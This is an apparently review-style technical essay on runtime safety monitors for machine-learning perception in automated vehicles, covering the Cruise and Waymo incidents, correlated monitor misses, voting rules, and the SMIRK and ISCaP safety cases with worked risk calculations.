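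In an earlier study, several of the same researchers found that braking in a straight line can be unsafe under their assumptions. They simulated a remotely driven car that lost its connection on an urban road with another vehicle behind it, and varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the following driver reacted. Brettin and colleagues conclude that a stop made without analysing the surroundings should not be called a "minimal risk maneuver", even if it ends safely.

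### Cruise: leaving a safe standstill

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but hit her, and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h.

The car had registered the collision but classified it as a side impact, according to the engineering firm Exponent, which analysed the crash for Cruise. The woman's lower legs remained visible in a wide-angle camera on the left side until the car's final stop. The software detected them briefly but neither classified nor tracked them. The car stopped for good only when a wheel spun abnormally and triggered another fault response.

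The fallback rested on the assumption that the car could reduce the risk after a side impact by getting out of traffic, which is sensible after a minor scrape. It also depended on nobody being under the car, which no sensor had established. The car needed no perception to remain at its first standstill, but it moved because of an incorrect perception result. In the terms used by Sinha and colleagues, it left something close to a recovery set and relied on the failed component to find a better one.

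In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that the car would stay where it was after certain collisions. The remedy addresses this crash, but it also means that some cars will block a lane after a minor impact. The car again has to work out from its sensors which collisions count. A more cautious rule would keep the car stationary after any contact with a person or an unidentified object until someone had checked underneath it. I think the delay would be justified, because holding up traffic unnecessarily is a much less serious mistake than moving the car with someone underneath, which can kill them.

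### Waymo: too many cars asking at once

The power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 exposed the opposite weakness. Traffic lights went dark across a large part of the city, and some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes, adding to the congestion.

Waymo explained a few days later that its cars recognise a dark traffic light and treat the junction as a four-way stop. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions on the day of the power cut. But a car sometimes asks a remote employee to confirm its decision. The power cut produced so many of these requests in a short time that a backlog built up, and some cars waited too long for an answer.

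This could have happened without any car misjudging its junction. Each car detected that the light was dark, and requesting confirmation was a cautious response. The procedure assumed that only a few cars would request it at once, which had been true in smaller power cuts.

The delay grows quickly once the assumption fails. Suppose the staff can answer 30 requests a minute and normally receive 10, so every car gets an answer almost immediately. If a power cut raises requests to 40 a minute, the queue grows by 10 cars every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask waits ten minutes. A test with one car at one dark junction would not reveal this delay.

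Waymo announced that it would give its cars information about local power cuts, so they could cross dark junctions more decisively, and improve its emergency procedures. If the cars send fewer requests for confirmation, a queue of requests is less likely to form. But the confirmations presumably caught some wrong decisions, which the cars now have to avoid without that check.

Under Regulation No. 157, a car may not move off after a minimal risk manoeuvre without manual input. That rule would have suited the Cruise car after its first stop, but if it were applied to hundreds of empty robotaxis in a power cut, someone would have to go out to each one. A fallback for a driverless fleet therefore needs a limit on how many cars may wait for help at once, and a plan for what the next car does when that limit is reached.

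## Combining several monitors

No single monitor covers everything that can go wrong behind the lorry, so an automated car needs several. Its designers have to decide what the car does when only one of them raises an alert.

### What each kind of monitor can detect

| What the monitor checks | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| ODD attributes | Rain, darkness, the wrong type of road | Detector errors in permitted conditions |
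| Novelty of the input | Images unlike the training data | Errors on ordinary images |
| Agreement between sensors | A radar echo where the camera detector reports nothing | Objects that both sensors miss |
| Plausibility over time | A vehicle that vanishes or jumps between frames | A vehicle that the detector never found |
| Hardware health | A loose connector, an overheated chip | A working camera with the sun in its lens |
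| Planned trajectory | A lane change that ends too close to another vehicle | A vehicle missing from the object list used for the check |

The trajectory check comes last in the chain, so it can catch planning errors. It can also catch some perception errors, but only if it has a separate source of information about the road.

Monitors also differ in the time span they examine. In *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, Kaakai and Raffi (2023) propose combining checks on the present, the near past and the near future. They argue that a well-designed system tolerates a single wrong prediction, whereas a lasting error is more likely to coincide with another failure. Suppose the measured distance to the lorry jumps back and forth between 50 and 54 metres. Each value is plausible, so only a check over several frames can detect the oscillation. A check on the trend can flag a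 problem before a value leaves its permitted range.

Results so far cover only present-time checks, on photographs of welds in a Renault factory. In an independent test on 11,000 images, these checks found 90 to 100 per cent of the blurred or badly lit photographs, and 68 to 79 per cent of the photographs they flagged were in fact poor. The test did not measure how many wrong verdicts on the welds the checks would catch.

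### When two monitors miss the same error

Suppose two monitors each miss 10 per cent of the detector's errors, and the car reacts if either raises a flag. An error then gets through only if both miss it. If q is the miss rate of each monitor and ρ the correlation between their misses, the joint miss rate is

q² + ρ × q(1 − q)

With independent monitors, ρ is 0 and the result is 1 per cent. With a correlation of 0.3, it is 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.037, or 3.7 per cent.

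A single shared weakness can produce that correlation. Suppose a tenth of the detector's errors occur in low sun. Each monitor misses about 59 per cent of those errors and 4.5 per cent of the rest, so its overall miss rate is still about 10 per cent. Even if the two monitors are independent within each condition, they jointly miss 3.7 per cent of all errors, and about 95 per cent of these joint misses occur in low sun. Adding a third monitor with the same weakness would reduce the joint misses only to 2.1 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for three fully independent monitors.

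False alarms add up as monitors are combined. If two independent monitors each raise a false alarm in 1 per cent of cases, at least one of them does so in 1 − 0.99² = 1.99 per cent. With six such monitors, the figure is 5.9 per cent.

In the earlier example of 100,000 cases with 100 errors, one monitor catches 90 errors and raises 999 false alarms. If the two monitors' misses have a correlation of 0.3, adding the second catches about 6 more errors and raises up to 989 more false alarms. This is worthwhile only if the response to a flag is mild.

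The monitors in a car often share sensors, so their errors are likely to be somewhat dependent. Dirt on a camera lens can spoil the image for the detector, the novelty check and the plausibility check at once. Shared training data has a similar effect. If the recordings contain few sunsets, an autoencoder and a network that estimates its own uncertainty may both be unreliable at sunset. Using different types of sensor reduces the problem, but fog can weaken both camera and lidar, and a lorry can hide the same car from every sensor.

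Kaakai and Raffi list as a design principle that a monitor should share no dangerous failure mode with the function it checks. The calculation above shows that monitors should not share dangerous failure modes with one another either. Engineers can estimate the joint miss rate only by running all the monitors on the same errors. They need many errors, because at a true rate of 1 per cent, 100 recorded errors contain only one joint miss on average.

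### Ways to combine the flags

A vehicle that reacts to an alarm from any single monitor misses the fewest errors but has the most false alarms. Engineers can reduce the false alarms by requiring several monitors to agree. In the table, each monitor is assumed to miss 10 per cent of errors and to raise false alarms in 1 per cent of the other cases. The dependent column uses the low-sun example.

| Rule | Missed errors, independent | Missed errors, dependent | False alarms, independent |
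|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Either of two | 1% | 3.7% | 1.99% |
| Both of two | 19% | 16.3% | 0.01% |
| Any of three | 0.1% | 2.1% | 2.97% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 6.9% | 0.03% |

Two-out-of-three voting makes sense only among monitors that can detect the same problem. A passed camera self-test is no evidence against a glare flag, because the self-test checks only the hardware. If the hardware monitor and the rain sensor could vote on glare, they would regularly outvote the only monitor that can detect it.

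Engineers can rank flags by severity, assigning a response to each one and having the car carry out the strictest response currently required. For example, glare in the rear camera rules out overtaking, a disagreement about the distance to a lorry ahead makes the car increase the gap, and rain starts a fallback. A monitor with many false alarms can then be limited to restricting a manoeuvre, so that it cannot stop the car. However, the responses do not always fit on one scale. If one flag requires hard braking and another indicates that a vehicle may be close behind, braking harder is not necessarily safer.

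A probabilistic model can use the output of every monitor, including those that raise no flag. Suppose again that the detector makes an error in 1 of 1,000 cases. If only one of two monitors raises a flag, the probability of an error is 0.9 per cent. If both do, it is 89 per cent for independent monitors, but only 21 per cent if their misses and their false alarms each have a correlation of 0.3. A model that wrongly assumes independence would therefore greatly overestimate the probability that perception had failed when both monitors raise a flag.

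*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) uses a Bayesian network, which links causes to effects and gives each link a probability. Its proof of concept, for automated valet parking, combines measured conditions such as rain, fog and light with the object detector's uncertainty, training data coverage and test results. While the car drives, the program enters the current conditions and calculates how far the evidence supports the detector.

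Such a model can represent dependence, for instance by making low sun a common cause of two missed alarms, but only if engineers know about the common cause and include it. One of the paper's rules multiplies the probabilities of individual events to get the probability that they all occur together, which is correct only if the events are independent. Experts supply the initial probabilities, which simulation or operating data can later refine.

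Some component has to turn the monitors' flags into one action. Kaakai and Raffi place a controller after the monitor to combine the monitor's output with the AI's. A fault in this component could disable every monitor at once, which is a good reason to keep its rule simple enough to test exhaustively.

### Any alarm counts: a test with an air taxi

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) tried the any-alarm rule in flight. In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) consider an air taxi that may land only if nobody is standing on the landing pad. They used a six-rotor drone as the air taxi and mannequins as people, and a small YOLO detector searched for them in images from a downward-facing camera.

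Four sub-monitors each checked one ODD limit:

- a height of 20 to 50 metres above ground, since people fill fewer pixels from higher up;
- a speed of at most 10 metres per second, to avoid motion blur;
- a camera angle within 10 degrees of vertical;
- a position inside a virtual boundary, which kept the background uniform.

Another monitor measured the image's brightness, saturation, entropy (as a stand-in for contrast) and share of edges. A safety switch marked the detections as trustworthy only if no monitor raised a flag.

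The drone recorded 6,993 images on 12 flights. In 587 labelled images, the detector found 51 per cent of the mannequins, and 74 per cent of its detections were correct. In the images within the ODD limits for height, speed and camera angle, these figures were 87 and 96 per cent. Six of the 12 flights broke a limit on purpose, so excluding images outside the limits would probably improve the average less in normal operation. The four ODD sub-monitors cannot flag the 13 per cent of mannequins that the detector missed within the limits, because they do not examine its detections.

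For one flight, Torens and colleagues blurred the images by putting three layers of adhesive tape over the lens. Only one of the four image measures, the edge value, could detect this blur. It never exceeded 0.01, compared with at least 0.1 in the other images, while brightness, saturation and entropy changed little. The test supports using several measures, though lighter blur would be harder to detect.

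Two of the ODD sub-monitors also share satellite positioning as a source. The height monitor subtracts the mapped terrain elevation from the satellite-based altitude, and the boundary monitor uses the satellite position, so one bad position fix could cause errors in both.

The any-alarm rule suits drone landing because the drone can hover and look again, or fly to another landing pad, and a pilot can inspect the image. A car can apply the same rule to overtaking, where it can also wait. In the DLR test, the monitors were not connected to the autopilot, so the results do not show how often false alarms would have prevented a landing.

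### Voting and switching on a test car

Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, give different responses to disagreement and novelty. Their design, from Clausthal University of Technology, runs several neural networks in parallel and combines their object lists. A function monitor compares the lists as follows:

1. It calculates a safe zone around the car from its speed, steering angle, braking distance and size.
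2. It ignores all objects outside the zone.
3. It compares the class, distance and box size that the networks report for each remaining object.
4. If the differences exceed limits from a hazard analysis, it raises a flag, and a voter excludes the deviating network from the combined list.

An anomaly monitor checks the camera images for anything unlike the training data. If it flags something, the car is meant to switch to a second perception path that uses no machine learning. This path clusters lidar points and compares the clusters with simple shapes, such as rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. The car can then continue with restrictions or stop. Both monitors also start a recording for later retraining, and a remote operator can intervene if the car cannot resolve the problem.

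It makes sense to treat disagreement between networks differently from a new scene. If one network disagrees with the rest, the car can keep using the others because they may still be right. But in a new scene all of them may be wrong, because none was trained on anything similar.

Aslam and colleagues tested the monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park, with one network for the camera and another for the lidar. They first put a box on the road with a picture of a car on it. The camera network classified the box as a lorry, while the lidar network assigned it no class. Once the box was inside the safe zone, the function monitor raised a flag and the car made an emergency stop. In the other test, a person lay on the road, and the car stopped after the anomaly monitor raised a flag. After the network was retrained with the recording, it recognised the person and the monitor no longer raised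 a flag.

When two networks disagree, neither has a majority. At least one is wrong, but the vehicle cannot tell which, so stopping was the only cautious response. A third network would help only if it made different mistakes. If it were another camera network and also mistook the picture for a lorry, the two camera networks would outvote the lidar.

Voting can also remove a correct detection. The design requires a majority of the networks to confirm an object in the safe zone before it enters the combined list. If only one of three networks detects a pedestrian, the voter would exclude the network that is right. For obstacles ahead, keeping every detection until good evidence contradicts it is usually safer, although the car will then brake more often for objects that aren't there.

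The comparison has practical limits too. Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024), in *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, describe an earlier version on a model car and note that camera and lidar deliver data at different rates. If two object lists are a tenth of a second apart, their distances to a car approaching at a relative speed of 50 km/h differ by 1.4 metres, even when both are correct. Another limit is that the safe zone extends in the direction of travel, so a car 100 metres behind in the left lane would probably lie outside it, and overtaking would need a different zone.

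Aslam and colleagues (2026) showed that each monitor can raise a useful flag, but they did not test the monitors together. Their evaluation was qualitative and used staged scenes in a car park, although they write in the abstract that "extensive vehicle testing" demonstrated the monitors' practical effectiveness. They give no rates for missed or false alarms and acknowledge that they have not yet validated the switch to the lidar path. The tests also do not show whether that path would recognise a person lying down, whose shape differs from that of someone standing.

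### How further training can weaken a monitor

Retraining after each flag should improve the driving software, but it also changes which errors remain for the monitor to catch. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022), Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli examined this effect in the CARLA driving simulator. A neural network drove the car directly from sensor data. A separate monitor without machine learning used lidar to measure the distance and relative speed of obstacles ahead, and braked if a crash was imminent.

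The experiment tested five versions of the network, saved during training, each in 2,400 scenarios with different routes and traffic. Each version first drove without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. The simulator then repeated the drive with the same actions, but the monitor could brake during the last two seconds before the recorded crash. The monitor's coverage is the share of these crashes that it prevented.

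Version 5 had more training than version 2 and drove more safely by itself, but crashed more often with the monitor:

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor, version 2 → 5 | Coverage, version 2 → 5 | Crashes per km with monitor, version 2 → 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
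| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

With twice as many vehicles, version 5 caused 26 per cent fewer crashes by itself but 18 per cent more with the monitor. The difference in normal traffic is so small that it could come from rounding. Combining version 5's crash rate with the coverage measured for version 2 would have given an estimate of 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over all four conditions, but the actual figure was 0.174.

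An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a network causes 80 situations that the monitor handles well, preventing 90 per cent of the crashes, and 20 that it handles badly, preventing 20 per cent. The monitor's coverage is 76 per cent, and 24 crashes remain. Training then reduces the total from 100 situations to 58. If 38 of these are easy for the monitor and 20 are hard, coverage falls to 66 per cent, but only about 20 crashes remain. If 31 are easy and 27 are hard, coverage falls to 57 per cent and about 25 crashes remain. Coverage falls in both cases, but the car becomes less safe only in the second, because the improved network causes more of the situations that the monitor handles badly.

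Terrosi and colleagues present their result as proof that the effect exists and do not claim that it is common. Their network was very immature, since even version 5 crashed about once every 3.4 kilometres in normal traffic. With the monitor, version 5 was still safer than version 1 in all four conditions. The simulation left out crashes that the monitor might cause, for example by braking in front of another vehicle.

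They conclude that engineers must test the network and its monitor together after every change to the network. The same reasoning probably applies to perception monitors. If retraining removes the detector errors that produce clear symptoms, the remaining errors will be harder to flag.

### Production cars with two driving stacks

A monitor can itself be a complete driving system. Kani, in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, says that the Mercedes-Benz CLA combines a learned system, which handles the whole task from sensing to driving, with a parallel "classical safety stack". According to NVIDIA, this second stack has safety-certified perception and planning. NVIDIA describes the CLA's system as "Level 2++", so the driver still has to supervise it.

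Kani does not explain how the car settles a disagreement between the two stacks. TechInformed's *CES 2026* (2026) reports a partial answer from NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said at the CES trade show in January 2026 that a "policy and safety evaluator" switches to the simpler system when confidence is low. If the evaluator relies on the learned system's own confidence, it may not switch when that system is confident and wrong. If it compares the two planned trajectories, it has to determine which one is right. For overtaking, the car can stay in its lane unless both stacks rate the manoeuvre as safe, but there is no such default when the choice is between braking and swerving.

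Kani also cites the CLA's award as the best performer of 2025 in the tests of Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme. Those tests cover crash protection and assistance functions such as emergency braking, but do not measure how often the classical stack corrects the learned one. TechInformed reports that Huang also said NVIDIA would continuously update the car with newer versions of its driving model. By the reasoning of Terrosi and colleagues, both stacks should be tested together again after each update.

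Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) similarly describes a separate validation layer onboard the company's driverless cars that verifies the trajectories from a generative model. In a later blog post, Waymo (2026) calls this layer independent and says that it monitors every proposed trajectory. The post also calls the layer "AI-based", so this is not a classical stack checking a learned one.

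In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, warns against relying on a single AI system because even the best models "still hallucinate". That warning applies to a learned checker too. Judging a trajectory may be easier than producing one, and a checker with different sensors or training data could catch many errors. But calling Waymo's validation layer independent does not show that its errors are independent of the driving model's. Axios reports that Waymo has driven more than 200 million driverless miles. That record is evidence about the driving model and the validation layer together, in the versions that drove those miles, and does not show how many unsafe trajectories the layer stopped.

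## The assurance argument, premise by premise

Waymo's 200 million driverless miles are evidence about a whole car, but a manufacturer needs approval before its own car has such a record. It therefore has to divide the question of safety into parts that engineers can test in advance. For a car with runtime monitors, the argument has six premises:

1. Engineers have identified the hazardous misperceptions and put an upper limit on how often they occur.
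2. The monitors flag a known share of them in time.
3. The planner acts on every flag.
4. The restricted driving or fallback that follows is itself safe enough.
5. False alarms add little risk.
6. The monitors do not fail together with perception.

The conclusion is that misperceptions cause few enough collisions. Worn brakes, software crashes and planning mistakes need arguments of their own.

### The risk as a sum

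The collision risk R per hour of driving is

R = e[(1 − d)m + d f] + a n

The values in the table are invented, but they show which quantities matter most.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| e | Hazardous misperceptions per hour | 0.001 |
| d | Share of them that the monitors flag in time | 0.9 |
| m | Probability that an unflagged one ends in a collision | 0.1 |
| f | Probability of a collision during the response to a justified flag | 0.001 |
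| a | False alarms per hour | 0.1 |
| n | Probability that the response to a false alarm causes a collision | 0.0001 |

With these values, unflagged misperceptions contribute 0.00001 collisions per hour, responses to justified flags contribute 0.0000009, and false alarms contribute another 0.00001. The total is about 0.000021, or one collision in 48,000 hours. Without a monitor, the risk would be e × m = 0.0001, or one collision in 10,000 hours.

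A more sensitive monitor might catch 99 per cent of the misperceptions but raise one false alarm an hour. Unflagged misperceptions then contribute only 0.000001, but false alarms contribute 0.0001. The total is again about 0.0001, so the car is no safer than it would be without a monitor.

In general, a monitor reduces the risk only if

d e (m − f) > a n

For the monitor that catches 90 per cent (d = 0.9), this allows up to 0.89 false alarms an hour. Raising d to 0.99 increases that limit by only 0.09 an hour, or about one more false alarm every 11 hours.

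The result depends heavily on what the car does after a flag. If the car just stays behind the lorry, n might be 0.000001 instead of 0.0001. With the sensitive monitor, the total would then fall to 0.000003, even with a false alarm every hour. A car that restricts overtaking after some flags and stops after others therefore needs a separate calculation for each response.

### Which misperceptions count

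For the overtaking example, a hazard analysis would list three perception errors: failing to detect a fast car behind, placing it too far back and underestimating its speed. Czarnecki and Salay want the perception specification to state a detection range for each scenario, along with the permitted uncertainty and delay. Engineers can then use labelled recordings to count the errors that exceed those limits. If they find none in 3,000 hours of representative driving, they can be 95 per cent confident that e is below 0.001, because if e were 0.001, they would have had only a 5 per cent chance of finding none.

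The count leaves out situations that appear in neither the analysis nor the recordings. Czarnecki and Salay acknowledge this and call for extensive road testing to discover scenarios that nobody could construct from existing knowledge. They also propose estimating the gap by measuring how often the car encounters novel inputs. Suppose a novelty monitor flags one unfamiliar scene every 100 hours, and engineers assume that a tenth of those scenes cause a hazardous misperception. Unfamiliar scenes would then add 0.001 hazardous misperceptions per hour, doubling e.

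This estimate omits unfamiliar scenes that the monitor accepts as normal, so it cannot close the gap completely. The manufacturer can argue only that it kept searching in new places and seasons until it stopped finding new kinds of hazard.

### The share caught in time

To show with 95 per cent confidence that d is at least 0.9, engineers would need to see the monitor catch 29 hazardous misperceptions out of 29. To show that d is at least 0.99, they would need 299 out of 299. If one hazardous misperception occurs every 1,000 hours, collecting 29 would take about 29,000 hours of driving, and collecting 299 would take about 299,000.

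Testers therefore have to produce errors deliberately, and the method they choose limits what the test can show. Deleting an approaching car from the object list can test a monitor that compares the list with the radar, but not one that looks for unusual images, because the image is still normal. Adding artificial glare to the recordings tests the image monitor, but only for glare that resembles the artificial kind.

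Another option is to use every missed vehicle in the recordings, including the harmless misses, which gives a much larger sample. This works only if monitors catch hazardous misses as often as harmless ones. The benchmark by Salvi and colleagues gives little support for that assumption, because their fuzzy monitor did slightly better than chance on missed objects in general but caught none of the 13 hazardous errors.

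A manufacturer can allow for a small sample by using the lower end of the confidence interval. If the monitor catches 27 of 30 errors in time, the measured share is 0.9, but the 95 per cent lower limit is about 0.76. With that value the risk is 0.000035 per hour, still well below 0.0001. This method accounts for chance variation in the sample, but not for any differences between the 30 errors and those that occur on the road.

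### What the planner does with a flag

This premise is the easiest to support, at least if the planner is conventional software. Testers can send the planner a flag at any moment and check the response without waiting for a real misperception. Overtaking a lorry takes about 15 seconds, so at 10 frames a second they need 150 runs to send the flag once at each frame in one traffic situation.

However, a planner can act on a flag and still do the wrong thing, such as braking beside the lorry because of a flag on the rear camera. The premise should therefore state that the planner carries out the response specified for that flag in that phase of the manoeuvre. Engineers can test this only after someone has specified the right response.

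A neural network planner is harder to test, because it might fail to respond to the flag in situations nobody tried. A separate program can remove overtaking from the list of options after the network has ranked them. If one flag in ten still had no effect, the share of misperceptions that led to a response would fall from 90 to 81 per cent, and the risk would rise to about 0.00003 per hour.

### Danger during the response

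Engineers can simulate thousands of fallback manoeuvres in different traffic and use track tests to check whether the simulated braking and steering are realistic. If no collision occurs in 3,000 representative manoeuvres, f, the probability that a fallback manoeuvre ends in a collision, is below 0.001 with 95 per cent confidence.

Fallback tests are hard to make "representative" because after a justified flag the car begins its fallback with perception already impaired. A test in which all sensors work doesn't show whether the car can find the hard shoulder with a blinded front camera. Cruise's car pulled over after a collision without detecting the woman underneath it. The tests should therefore reproduce the fault that triggered the flag, and the fallback should use only what still works, as in the reserve plan of Sinha and colleagues.

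In the example, making f ten times higher would raise the total only from 0.00002 to 0.00003, because a justified flag occurs about once in 1,100 hours. But the car carries out the same manoeuvre after false alarms, which are over 100 times more frequent. If stopping on a motorway carries a risk of 0.001 from other traffic however well perception works, then n is also 0.001, and false alarms alone contribute 0.0001 per hour, which cancels the whole benefit of the monitor.

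### Harm from false alarms

Engineers can measure the rate of false alarms fairly quickly. At 0.1 an hour, 1,000 hours of ordinary driving produces about 100 false alarms, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20 per cent. The harm per false alarm, n, is much harder to measure. To show that n is below 0.0001, the car would have to respond to 30,000 false alarms without causing a collision, which would take 300,000 hours at the same rate.

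For a mild response, such as staying behind a lorry for another minute, the manufacturer can instead argue that the car is driving normally. Human drivers do this all the time, so it does not surprise the drivers behind. The manufacturer cannot make this argument for an unexpected stop in the lane.

If false alarms cause a Level 3 system to repeatedly ask the driver to take over for no visible reason, the driver may respond more slowly to a justified request. A higher false-alarm rate then increases f, although the sum treats the two as separate. The manufacturer can limit this effect by reserving takeover requests for the monitor's most reliable flags.

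### Monitors that fail with perception

So far d has been a single number, but a monitor may perform worst in the conditions that cause the most misperceptions. In the table's example, the car spends 5 per cent of its time in low sun. The average e is still 0.001, and the other values are the same as in the first example.

| | Ordinary light | Low sun | All driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous misperceptions per hour (e) | 0.0005 | 0.0105 | 0.001 |
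| Share flagged in time (d) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Collisions per hour (R) | 0.000015 | 0.00054 | 0.000042 |

If engineers measured d only in ordinary light, they would calculate a risk of 0.00002, about half the true average. The risk in low sun is 26 times that figure, and a commuter who drives west every evening spends far more than 5 per cent of their driving time in low sun.

Engineers have to calculate d separately for each condition to find such dependence, and this reveals only the causes that someone thought to look for. A manufacturer can respond by claiming no more than its worst tested condition supports. If it uses a d of 0.5 for all driving, the average risk is 0.00006, which is still lower than without a monitor. It can also remove low sun from the ODD if the car can reliably detect it.

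### SMIRK: a flag that prevents braking

Few developers publish a complete safety case for machine learning in a vehicle. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents one for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. It follows AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. AMLAS has six stages, from defining the scope of the argument to deploying the trained network, and calls for 34 documents or other pieces of evidence.

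The ODD is very narrow: a single-lane country road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. SMIRK decides whether to brake as follows:

1. The radar finds an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds.
2. A small YOLOv5 network checks whether the camera image shows a pedestrian there.
3. An autoencoder rejects that part of the image as out of distribution if its reconstruction error exceeds 0.004.
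4. A set of simple rules checks whether the result is plausible, for example that the pedestrian is not flying.
5. The car brakes if the combined confidence is high enough.

An out-of-distribution verdict therefore prevents braking and leaves the driver in control. This is the opposite of the cautious response expected from a driverless car. It follows from the hazard analysis, in which Borg and colleagues judged that a driver can still brake for a pedestrian SMIRK misses, but can do almost nothing about sudden braking for a harmless object. They built the autoencoder mainly to prevent such "ghost braking".

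Engineers from a company that had not helped develop the network then tested it on people and objects that were not in the training data. The table gives the results for distances up to 80 metres.

| | Detector alone | Detector with autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Images with the pedestrian detected | 151,976 | 149,214 |
| Images with the pedestrian missed | 210 | 2,972 |
| False detections | 330 | 23 |
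| False detections per image (limit 0.1%) | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone produced too many false detections, and the autoencoder brought them well below the limit. But with the autoencoder, the system missed 14 times as many pedestrians. The autoencoder rejected 2,762 correct detections and 307 false ones, a ratio of about nine to one. The ratio would differ on a real road, because 97 per cent of the test images showed a pedestrian.

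The breakdown by distance and type of pedestrian is more worrying. All 2,762 rejected detections were within 50 metres, where braking is most urgent, and 2,546 of them (92 per cent) were of the male pedestrian. The only man in these test images was a construction worker, whereas the three people in the training data wore casual or business clothes. The autoencoder probably flagged his unfamiliar appearance, as its designers intended, even though the detector had recognised him correctly. If his detections were rejected as the car approached, SMIRK would not brake for him.

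Once SMIRK has rejected an object, it also keeps treating that object as an anomaly, whatever later frames contain. One wrong rejection can therefore prevent braking for the rest of the approach.

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but for one requirement this depends on which of two stated limits applies. Under the specification, at most 1 per cent of five-frame sequences may contain two or more misses, but the table of test results gives the limit as 3 per cent. With the autoencoder, the result was 2.3 per cent, so SMIRK meets only the second limit. Without the autoencoder, it would meet both.

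The tests of the complete system were more favourable. SMIRK braked in all 25 planned scenarios with a pedestrian, four of which featured the construction worker. It avoided a collision in 23, and in the other two the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres away. It never braked for a geometric shape in 26 runs, 13 of them planned scenarios and 13 versions with randomly altered distances and speeds. Even if those 26 runs were a random sample, they would be compatible with a ghost-braking rate of up to 11 per cent.

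The evidence for the autoencoder is narrow in other ways. The only unfamiliar objects were spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders, and SMIRK has to switch off the autoencoder for objects closer than 10 metres because its results are unreliable at that range. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated scenes contain only what they put there, and they warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

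The AMLAS argument includes the claims that the finished system monitors erroneous inputs and outputs sufficiently and that it responds to them acceptably. Borg and colleagues support both claims with the autoencoder and the driver. In the risk sum, a wrongly rejected pedestrian is a false alarm, and n is the probability that the driver also fails to brake. They judged that drivers could cope but did not test any, so the safety case contains no measured value for n. In a driverless car, n would be close to 1, so the same design would be indefensible.

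SMIRK is only a demonstrator, and its developers published the code, images and test reports so that others could examine the argument. Without the separate figures for each type of pedestrian, nobody outside the project could have found the problem with the construction worker.

### A stopped car every 500 metres

Salvi and colleagues built their safety case on a template called ISCaP (Integration Safety Case for Perception), which connects the error rate of a perception component to the collision risk of the whole vehicle. Their case covers a single hazard, a stopped car ahead that the detector misses. It multiplies three numbers:

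- The car travels at 40 km/h and processes 10 frames a second, so it moves 1.11 metres per frame. If it meets a stopped car every 500 metres, the rate is 0.0022 stopped cars per frame.
- The detector misses 0.23185 of them. This figure is weighted by how common each set of conditions is and includes an allowance for sampling error.
- Every miss leads to a crash, so the last number is 1.

The product is 0.00051 hazardous misperceptions per frame. At 36,000 frames an hour, that amounts to about 18 crashes an hour. Counting the stopped cars directly gives the same result. At 40 km/h the car passes 80 of them an hour, and 23 per cent of 80 is about 18.

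Salvi and colleagues give only the figure per frame and leave a human expert to judge whether it is acceptable. No expert could accept 18 crashes an hour, but the real figure would be much lower, because in their scenario a crash takes 14 consecutive misses. How often that happens depends on how strongly one frame resembles the next:

| Assumption | Crashes per hour |
|---|---|
| Every miss causes a crash | 18 |
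| 14 misses in a row; each miss is followed by another 90% of the time | 4.7 |
| 14 misses in a row; frames are independent | 0.0000001 |

All three results follow from the same miss rate, and separate test photographs cannot show which assumption is closest to the truth. Measuring how long misses last is therefore far more important to the safety case than measuring the per-frame miss rate more precisely.

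It is also unclear whether the 23 per cent covers only hazardous misses, as in the formula, or all misperceptions, as labelled in the table of results. About 0.6 per cent of the validation images within the ODD had a hazardous miss. If that were the right rate, and every miss still caused a crash, there would be roughly one crash every two hours. However, the two rates are not directly comparable, because most images contain no stopped car ahead.

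The case assumes that it covers every relevant hazard and that another monitor detects whenever the car leaves the ODD. The ODD excludes two groups of conditions. For one of them, clear nights on city streets, the case specifies a brightness of 18.167, a contrast of 2.18 and a clearness of 0.12, without any tolerance. A real image would almost never match these numbers exactly, so someone still has to decide how close an image must be to count as a match. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that a single example may not represent its group well.

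The calculation does not include any safety benefit from the runtime monitor that the paper proposes, which is the right choice given the monitor's benchmark results. Even if the monitor had caught 90 per cent of the hazardous errors and every response had been harmless, the first row of the table would still give 1.8 crashes an hour.

### What the standards require

Four documents give manufacturers more detailed guidance on such arguments. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality and was still a draft when Borg and colleagues wrote their case. ISO/PAS 8800 covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles, and ISO/TS 5083 covers the design and testing of complete automated driving systems. UL 4600, from the American standards organisation UL, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision.

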